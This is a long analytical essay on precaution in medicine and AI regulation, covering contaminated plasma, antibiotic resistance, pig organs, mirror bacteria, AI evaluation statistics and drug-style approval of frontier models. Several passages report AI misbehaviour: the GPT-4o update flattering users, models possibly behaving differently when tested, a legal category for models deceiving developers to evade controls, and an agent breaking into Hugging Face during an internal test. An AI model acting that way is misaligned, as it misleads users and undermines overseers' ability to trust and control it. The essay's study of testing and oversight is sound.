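People with haemophilia bleed dangerously because their blood lacks a protein needed for clotting. From the early 1970s, companies extracted the missing proteins from donated plasma and sold them as a concentrate that patients could inject. Companies pooled plasma from 2,000 to 25,000 donors to make each lot, as *Evidence of HIV exposure and transient seroreactivity* describes. One infected donor could contaminate the treatment of many patients.

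HIV began infecting American patients in 1978, and about half of all people with haemophilia in the US eventually caught it. *Directed Donation* reports that among those treated between 1982 and 1984, 74% of patients on one type of concentrate and up to 90% on another had antibodies to HIV. AIDS usually takes years to develop after infection, so doctors did not report the first cases in people with haemophilia until 1982, when the virus had been in the blood supply for about four years.

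Companies and blood services first asked people at high risk of AIDS not to donate. In 1985 they added a blood test, which detected about 99% of infected donations. This made an ordinary transfusion from one donor much safer but was not enough for pooled plasma, according to *The Evolution of the Safety of Plasma Products from Pathogen Transmission*. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. If a fraction p of donors are infected, the chance that a pool of n donors contains HIV is

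1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table sets p at 1.2 in 1,000, the estimated rate in the US population in 1982–83, and assumes that the test then removes 99% of infected donations.

| Donors per pool | Contaminated pools, no test | Contaminated pools, with test | Chance that a patient using ten lots meets HIV, with test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 91% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 25,000 | Nearly 100% | 26% | 95% |

A contaminated lot would not necessarily infect everyone who used it, but a test that missed one infected donation in 100 would still have left patients who needed frequent treatment in serious danger.

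Manufacturers solved this by destroying viruses in the plasma product with heat or chemicals. Some had already been heating their concentrates to reduce hepatitis, and the heat also worked against HIV. They did not need to know which donors were infected, or even identify every virus present. New HIV infections in people with haemophilia virtually stopped by 1987. *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the “Blood Scandals” 1995–2024* shows no HIV among American patients born after 1984, and no hepatitis C among those born after 1992.

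Both safeguards are still in use. Since 1999, laboratories in richer countries have also tested donors for the genetic material of HIV and hepatitis C, which reveals infections before antibodies appear (*The prevalence of HTLV-1 and its Co-Infection with HCV, HBV and HIV* explains the method). Patients can also use clotting factors grown in cells instead of extracted from plasma. Some people still receive plasma products not treated to destroy viruses, and their safety depends on donor screening.

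### Antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic can pass every trial, cure the patient and still harm someone else. It kills the susceptible bacteria in the patient and leaves the resistant ones, which may then spread to people who have never taken the drug. A trial usually follows its participants for a few weeks, so it will miss nearly all of this harm.

The harm is also hard to attribute. A doctor can see that a patient's infection is resistant, but can't say whose prescription made it so. *Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens* reports an estimate that resistant bacteria caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only patients who would have lived if an ordinary antibiotic had worked. A broader estimate of 4.71 million includes every death to which a resistant infection contributed. The forecasts for 2050 are 1.91 million and 8.22 million,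 respectively. These figures depend heavily on statistical models. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, the study behind them, drew on 520 million records but also produced estimates for countries with no data.

Doctors can't withdraw antibiotics, because too many patients would die without them. Hospitals and health services try to slow the spread of resistance instead. They discourage prescriptions for colds and other illnesses that antibiotics don't treat, keep some newer drugs in reserve, and isolate patients who carry dangerous strains. Governments monitor which drugs are failing so that doctors can choose others.

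These measures are not keeping up. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* summarises a World Health Organization report in which one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that the organisation tracks, typically by 5% to 15% a year, which compounds to between 28% and 100% over five years. Monitoring is also patchy. In 2023, 48% of countries sent no data, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

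Taleb and colleagues exempt antibiotics from their precautionary rule as long as the use of the drugs stays local. It hasn't, since resistant bacteria travel between countries. Applying the rule strictly could therefore mean giving up one of medicine's most valuable inventions. A better conclusion is that harm can spread around the world without amounting to ruin. Resistance builds up over years, and in that time chemists can sometimes find new drugs and people can change how they use the old ones.

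### Organs from pigs

Surgeons have begun transplanting kidneys from genetically modified pigs because far too few people donate organs. The patient accepts a large personal risk, as with any experimental treatment. But a pig virus could also adapt to the patient, whose immune system is suppressed to protect the organ, and then spread to other people.

Breeders raise donor pigs in sealed buildings with filtered air and sterilised food and water to keep out most viruses (*Logistics of clinical xenotransplantation*). But hygiene cannot remove porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), because they are part of the pig's DNA and pass from parent to offspring (*Characterization of porcine endogenous retrovirus insertion in Jeju native pigs*). Scientists can inactivate PERVs by gene editing, and some companies breed pigs with this edit.

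Researchers have so far found no sign that PERVs have infected a recipient. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, a summary of conference research, concludes that infection is not currently the main obstacle to these transplants. But screening has failed at least once. In 2022, a man in Maryland received the first genetically modified pig heart, which turned out to carry a different pig virus even though tests on the pig had been negative. He died after two months. The virus is not known to have spread to anyone else. *Xenotransplantation in Nephrology* reports that there is still no standard protocol for which pathogens to test for, or when.

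The first formal trials are too small to settle the risk of infection. United Therapeutics' EXPAND trial will give pig kidneys to an initial group of six people, the first of whom received one in October 2025. If none of the six caught a pig virus, the true infection rate could still be as high as 39%. The rival company eGenesis plans to start a trial with 33 patients in 2027, which on its own could lower that bound to about 9%. Neither bound would be low enough to give much reassurance about an infection that might start an epidemic from a single patient.

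Regulators therefore plan for an infection that nobody has predicted. *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation* reports that US guidance recommends monitoring recipients for a long time or for life, storing samples from the patient and the pig, and arranging to investigate any unexplained illness. Monitoring may continue even if surgeons remove the organ. Recipients should not donate blood, and neither should people who regularly come into contact with their blood or saliva.

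Patients in ordinary trials can leave whenever they like, so a duty to accept lifelong monitoring is unusual. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* argues that this conflict mostly disappears in practice, since anyone with a transplanted organ needs medical care for life. This is true while the organ is working, but it doesn't cover a patient who has had the organ removed, or a spouse who never agreed to a transplant. According to *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*, proposals to bind patients in advance to future monitoring are contested, especially when parents agree on behalf of a child.

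Surveillance is a reasonable safeguard only if an infection would spread slowly enough for doctors to catch it within the first few cases. Retroviruses tend to pass through blood and sex rather than through the air, so slow spread is plausible for PERVs. But HIV is also a retrovirus, and it spread for years before anyone noticed.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a reproducing cell made entirely of reversed molecules.

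In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Several of the scientists had previously regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

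The harm from a bacterium that multiplies in the wild would meet none of the three conditions. It has no obvious upper limit, one escape could infect a vast number of people, and nobody could recall the bacterium. A field trial would not help, because it would mean releasing the bacterium, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

The case therefore rests on reasoning about mechanisms, and it could be wrong. A mirror bacterium would struggle to find food because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists think it could still live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that someone could engineer it to use others. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings.

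The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* calls making such a cell infeasible at present, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away. But chemists have already built some of the parts, including mirror enzymes (BBC Science Focus).

The proposed substitute for testing is a moratorium. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended one, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out paying for attempts to make mirror organisms (ECOticias). Scientists behind the 2024 warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

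The moratorium gives up very little, so the objection that precaution forbids too much is weak here. Chemists could still make mirror molecules for drugs without building a cell. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall argued in June 2026 that even a remote chance of escape must count if an escape could threaten humanity's existence. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, agrees with them about mirror life but accuses them of inconsistency, because they have supported experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His complaint shows how hard the principle is to apply when defenders of risky research expect real benefits from it.

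A voluntary moratorium binds only those who agree to it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to begin work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because these take a long time. They would not rely much on preparing defences in case a mirror organism is created.

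On 20 July 2026 the US banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The ban does not generally cover work done only on computers, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research will require a new law.

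## Testing and monitoring AI models by medical methods

AI companies release new models every few months and learn a good deal from what happens next, whereas nobody could safely learn about mirror bacteria by releasing them. The case for letting AI companies work this way, as drug companies do, depends on the claim that a good test can justify relying on something nobody can explain.

### The argument from opaque medicine

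London's 2019 argument starts from Aristotle's distinction between people who know from experience that a remedy works and people who can also explain why. Structural engineers usually understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Doctors often know only that a drug works, and London thinks they are right to prescribe it if good trials support it.

He adds that doctors have done harm by trusting explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol developed the disease more often than the control group.

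London writes about AI systems that make one kind of medical decision, such as diagnosing eye disease from a photograph of the retina. Patients suffer when doctors insist on a system whose reasoning they can follow over an opaque one that makes fewer mistakes. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, run trials comparing it with ordinary care, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

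This claim is narrower than it may seem. Doctors can check a retinal diagnosis against what the patient turns out to have, but a chatbot's users can ask it anything, and many of their questions have no agreed answer.

The philosopher Berman Chan replied in 2023 that lithium is a poor comparison for opaque AI systems. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it steadies mood, but does know why it suits a particular patient. In trials, a known share of people of a similar age with the same illness improved. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, the doctor can't tell which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Patients with a frightening diagnosis may not believe a doctor who can't explain it, and those with bad side effects may stop a treatment that nobody can justify to them.

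Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system as a writer uses a spellchecker, accepting only suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. A doctor may also use one for patients so ill that they have little to lose.

Chan is right about what the doctor knows, but that doesn't settle how much accuracy a patient should give up for an explanation. Suppose an opaque system gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right and a doctor working alone gets 80. If the doctor accepts only what she can confirm, some of the ten extra patients the system would have diagnosed correctly will get the wrong diagnosis. Most of them would probably prefer the right one without an explanation. Chan's position would be much stronger if the figures were 81 and 80.

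### Intellectual debt

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain accepts that it can be sensible to use things nobody understands, but he compares this to borrowing money and calls the missing explanation an intellectual debt. Chemists took almost a century to explain how aspirin works, and Zittrain worries that AI will lead people to take on far more intellectual debt.

An unexplained system can fail in ways that nobody expects. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser identified it as guacamole. The recogniser's high accuracy on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness.

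Unexplained systems can also interact. Zittrain describes two booksellers on Amazon whose prices were set by software. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27% every round. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, and a used biology textbook did reach that price in 2011.

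Zittrain compares interactions between AI models to those between drugs, which often come to light only after the drugs go on sale. Pharmacologists can predict some harmful combinations by finding out which liver enzymes break down a drug, as they learned to do after terfenadine. AI developers have no comparable way to predict how two models will affect each other. Zittrain recommends keeping a public record of where unexplained systems are in use and investigating the most important ones first.

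### The learning ensemble

Ratti and Zuchowski take a more cautious view of the comparison with medicine. They don't argue that because trials work for drugs, similar tests must work for AI. They call the analogy "generative", meaning that it suggests a way of working that researchers then have to adapt and try out. What they borrow is the process by which researchers assemble an intervention ensemble, the information about dose, patients and outcomes that makes a drug usable. They call the AI version a learning ensemble and divide it into three dimensions:

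- the boundaries of reliability, such as who should use the system, on what equipment, and with what data
- performance, including how often the system is wrong for each group of people and how certain it is of an answer
- function, meaning what the output is for and whether it can serve that purpose

A good ensemble should show that the system works where its developers built it, and let users elsewhere judge whether it will work for them too. Several systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did not work elsewhere because they had picked up differences between data sets, such as how the patients were positioned. Their developers might have avoided this by using more varied images and describing them better.

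An accurate system can still be unsuitable for its purpose. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. That was true, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit to intensive care, it could have turned away patients whose lives that care was saving. London argues, as do Ratti and Zuchowski, that developers should state what a system is for and test it for that purpose.

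This scheme is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Its developers can describe the training data and report test scores, but they can't list everything that hundreds of millions of people will use it for. They could write a learning ensemble for a chatbot that answers questions about one company's products, but could hardly write one for the general-purpose model it runs on.

### How the parts correspond

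AI companies already have a rough equivalent of most of the medical system.

| Medicine | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves | Usually no control group; the prompts are not a random sample of real use; a model may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Raising the dose in steps | Giving a model to a few users first, then to more | Each new user gets the full model |
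| Pharmacovigilance | Monitoring how people use the model | The company sees the conversation but not what the user does next |
| The label | Rules about permitted uses, and filters that block some requests | No doctor or pharmacist checks who is asking, or why |

The comparison with dose is the weakest. A low first dose limits how badly a drug can hurt any one volunteer. Giving a model to 1,000 people instead of a million limits how many users it can hurt, but not what one of them can do with it. A closer equivalent would be to limit what the model may do. A company could first let it answer questions, then run programs in a closed environment, and only later send emails or spend money.

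Monitoring an AI model is easier than monitoring a drug in one respect. The FDA's database doesn't show how many people took a drug, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can count every conversation. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's parameters, because people can then run the model on their own machines.

AI products also change much faster than drugs. Modafinil is the same molecule it was in 1998, so old trials still apply. A company may update a chatbot several times a year, so a test of an earlier version is only indirect evidence about the current one.

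### Counting harmful answers

Companies test whether a model will help with something dangerous by sending it prompts designed to provoke a harmful answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight public sets of such prompts, the largest with 2,100. The table uses the exact version of the rule of three to show what a perfect score on a set would establish.

| Prompts, none with a harmful answer | Upper bound on the harmful rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
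|---|---|---|
| 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A model that scored perfectly on 2,100 prompts could still give about 140 harmful answers a day if people sent it 100,000 dangerous requests a day.

Even these bounds assume that the prompts are independent. If testers wrote many of them from the same few templates, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. With a correlation of 0.01, 2,100 prompts would be about as informative as 95 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.14% to about 3%.

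A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it chooses its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for about 7.5% of prompts, a single answer from one small model gave the wrong impression of how it usually responded. Collecting three answers to each prompt reduced this share to about 5%.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

A doctor who measures the lithium in a patient's blood can spot danger before the patient is poisoned. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, looked for a similar early warning in AI models. They wanted to predict whether a model would misbehave at least once in 100,000 queries after testing it on only 1,000, none of which had produced the behaviour.

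Researchers measured how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include some with even higher probabilities.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it. If the probability for the worst query is 1 in 10ᵏ, the straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction.

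Suppose the worst query in 100 typically gets a harmful answer one time in a million, so k is 6, and the worst in 1,000 gets one time in 10,000, so k is 4. The fraction is two-thirds, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | k | Harmful answers to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
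| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores.

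Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which saved computing time but ignored the many other ways a model could word the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast depends on real users sending the same kinds of query as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their approach once they see how a model responds. The researchers checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested, whereas the public may send billions.

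Later studies have addressed some of these problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) replaces the fixed sentence with a more efficient way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of single rare events, which could go into the forecast.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that, even with better measurement, the line can't account for a dangerous kind of request that never came up in the test. If one request in 10,000 is this kind, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none, but a million users sending one request each would send about 100. Fialuridine's early trials had the same weakness, because they were too short to reveal the liver damage. The paper also found that the riskiest cases on some natural prompts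 were worse than the line predicted.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but that doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

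Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in, although the participants knew their own.

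The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without them (6.6%).

Nine successes in total are too few to show whether chatbots help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

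Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates.

Other results suggest that chatbots helped a little. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with chatbots also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence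 than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The trial gives a rough upper limit on how much those chatbots helped ordinary beginners. It is weaker evidence about a determined person with some training, and the researchers warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Its results also become outdated quickly. Two of the companies released stronger models during the trial, and participants had them for only the last few weeks.

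### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised foolish plans and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI later said that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which probably rewarded flattery. The update did well in the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released it.

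An AI company can compare two versions of a model on thousands of users within days, much faster than a drug company can compare two drugs. But when OpenAI did this, it measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. Cardiologists had made a similar mistake when they judged encainide by how well it suppressed extra heartbeats.

OpenAI withdrew the update that made its chatbot flatter users within days, whereas Merck took more than five years to withdraw rofecoxib. The flattery was obvious in ordinary conversations, and users could compare the new version with the previous week's. Nobody knows how many users made a bad decision because of the flattery. If a chatbot instead made lonely people slightly more isolated over a year, the harm would be as hard to detect as heart attacks caused by a painkiller.

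### Who has to report an incident

OpenAI published its explanation voluntarily. Several governments now require AI companies to report the most serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*

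Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

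An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Act's accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

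California's 15-day reporting deadline matches the one American drug companies have for serious and unexpected reactions. But the FDA gathers many reports of suspected harm to single patients, while California's law covers a few extreme events and would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update.

The public will also learn less from AI incident reports than from drug reports. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* notes that the expert report behind the state's approach suggested a public registry of incidents, like those for aircraft and drugs. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records laws, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Secrecy may make companies more willing to admit to a security flaw, but it prevents outside researchers from looking for patterns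 in the reports, as they can with drug reports.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They point out that risks that were hypothetical a few years ago, such as models breaking into outside databases, have since been documented. They add that California still needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

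### Where the methods fit best

Medical methods work best for AI when harm is frequent, visible and confined to the person using the system. A hospital's diagnostic software nearly meets these conditions. Suppose doctors miss 7% of cases of an eye disease and an AI system misses 5%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 4,400 patients with the disease, half diagnosed by each method, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national screening programme could find that many, and doctors could follow them up to see which diagnoses were correct. If the software proved worse, the hospital could stop using it.

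Chatbots that give advice on health, money or relationships are a harder case because the company rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. It could still randomly assign users to two versions of a model and ask them months later how they were doing. This would cost more than counting thumbs-up ratings, but it would measure harm more directly.

A British proposal from September 2026 would authorise medical AI in stages, starting with limited use and allowing wider use as evidence accumulates. This suits software whose performance may differ from one hospital to another. But developers might be slow to produce the evidence, as drug companies often are when the FDA approves a drug on condition of further study. The regulator would therefore need to withhold wider permission until it had the results.

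## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

The FDA controls new drugs by refusing to approve them until it has the evidence. Since 2023, scientists, policy researchers and some heads of AI companies have suggested controlling frontier AI models in the same way. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what makes the system work for drugs and whether AI has the same features.

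### Required tests and the power to refuse

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, calls the system approval regulation. Under it, a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Many rules give regulators only one of these powers. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made AI developers report some test results to the government but gave no one the power to block a release.

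A regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a model that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The flaw would do $2 billion of damage, but the company would bear only $100 million of that. A $20 million test that was certain to find the flaw would prevent $100 million of damage on average, but only $5 million of that saving would go to the company. The company would skip the test if it could. If it can't sell the model without the test, it will pay the $20 million because it expects to earn far more from the sales.

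Drug companies also have an incentive to keep the regulator's trust, because they will need approval for future products. They make most of their money from their newest drugs, partly because of patents. AI companies would probably have a similar incentive, since they too depend on new products.

### How well AI fits

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation needs an identifiable product, identifiable companies, measurable risks, and testing and development that a regulator can observe. Frontier models meet each of these conditions less well than drugs do.

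A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but people can change an AI model. They can train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either may make it more dangerous. A regulator could never keep up with approving every modified version, but if it ignored modifications, it might approve a harmless model whose modified versions are dangerous. Evidence is also harder to combine when it comes from different versions of a model, whereas the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients who all took the same drug.

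Regulators know who makes frontier models today because few companies can afford to train them. Cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations do so too. The business that offers a model to the public may also not have built it, and may lack the staff or information to test it properly.

Measuring the risks is harder still. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know how to detect it and roughly what it leads to. Nobody has a list of AI harms that are understood this well. Some harms are known, but nobody can reliably estimate their probability, and people may not have thought of others yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model to the officials who ran stress tests on American housing finance before 2008. Those officials tested for a fall in house prices, but not for one severe enough. A model may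 also behave better in a test than in use.

Approval before sale assumes that a product does little harm until someone sells it. A company can keep a failed drug in storage, but an AI model can cause harm before its release, because a thief who copies its parameters has the whole product and the company may use it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the break-in began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A regulator that examined models only before release would have acted too late to prevent the break-in.

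The regulator would also have to know what companies were doing. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice an undeclared project, but that wouldn't help if the project were in a country that didn't cooperate.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk the most serious obstacles to approval regulation for AI. They present their analysis as a research agenda and explicitly deny that it proves such regulation impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. From 1906 the US government could act against a bad drug only after it was on sale, and the later rules depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Regulators could similarly learn how to do more from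 lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough accident could happen before regulators have learned enough, and that it could be hard to recover from.

### Three proposals

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe Before Sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. The report proposed that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe before releasing them. Regulators and outside experts would need enough access to a model to check the evidence themselves. Approval might also extend to businesses that build products on someone else's model, since their choices affect the risk.

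Salvador worked out a procedure in more detail in *Certified Safe* (2024), using the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will develop, and shows that its safety and security measures are in place. It can't start without the regulator's permission.
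2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the developer may release it and what precautions must continue afterwards.

This deals with theft and internal use better than a single check before release. Salvador chose the FAA for its safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision near Washington then killed 67 people in January 2025. But aircraft engineers understand why wings crack and engines fail, so the FAA can write a fairly complete list of requirements. Salvador says the main challenges for his plan include writing such a list for AI and finding reliable experiments to go with it.

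The best-known supporter of drug-style approval is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's neural networks. On a podcast in October 2026, he said that a drug company has to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and called a similar process "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

In November he told the *Guardian* that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He compared releasing models first and suing the companies later to what happened with thalidomide.

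Hinton's standard is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a drug. When the FDA weighed natalizumab's benefits against its dangers, it considered one disease, and the benefits and dangers affected mostly the same patients. A regulator judging a general-purpose model would have to weigh help with millions of people's work against, say, a cyberattack on a hospital whose patients had never used the model. A trial of the model's users would not measure the harm to those patients.

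### Objections and replies

Critics object that requiring approval would delay new models. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, argued in July 2026 that a central agency would put "sand in the gears", as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. Economists made a similar complaint about the 1962 drug amendments. Delay could matter more for AI because models go out of date quickly, while a drug may stay in use for decades. If a company replaces its model every six months, a 90-day review takes up half of that time.

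Supporters can reply that people would still have the previous model while they waited for approval, so they would lose only the improvement. This reply is good when the improvement is small, but weaker if the new model could, for example, find security flaws that the old one missed. A regulator could also approve a company's safety procedures and check them continuously, instead of reviewing every model from scratch. Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, favours licensing competing groups of experts who can update their tests without waiting for a new law.

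Approval may also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and the tests. A commentary by Amuse on X, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that a shortage of qualified inspectors could work like a ban. If only three firms could inspect models and each appointment took nine months, a new company might run out of money while it waited. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but the exemption would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, so the concentration that critics fear may be part of what makes approval feasible.

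President Trump's main worry is that China may catch up if American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese ones don't. The history of drugs is somewhat reassuring, because Europe used to have looser standards than the US and eventually tightened them. But a foreign drug company must satisfy the FDA before it can sell to Americans, while anyone can download a foreign model whose developer has published its parameters. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs.

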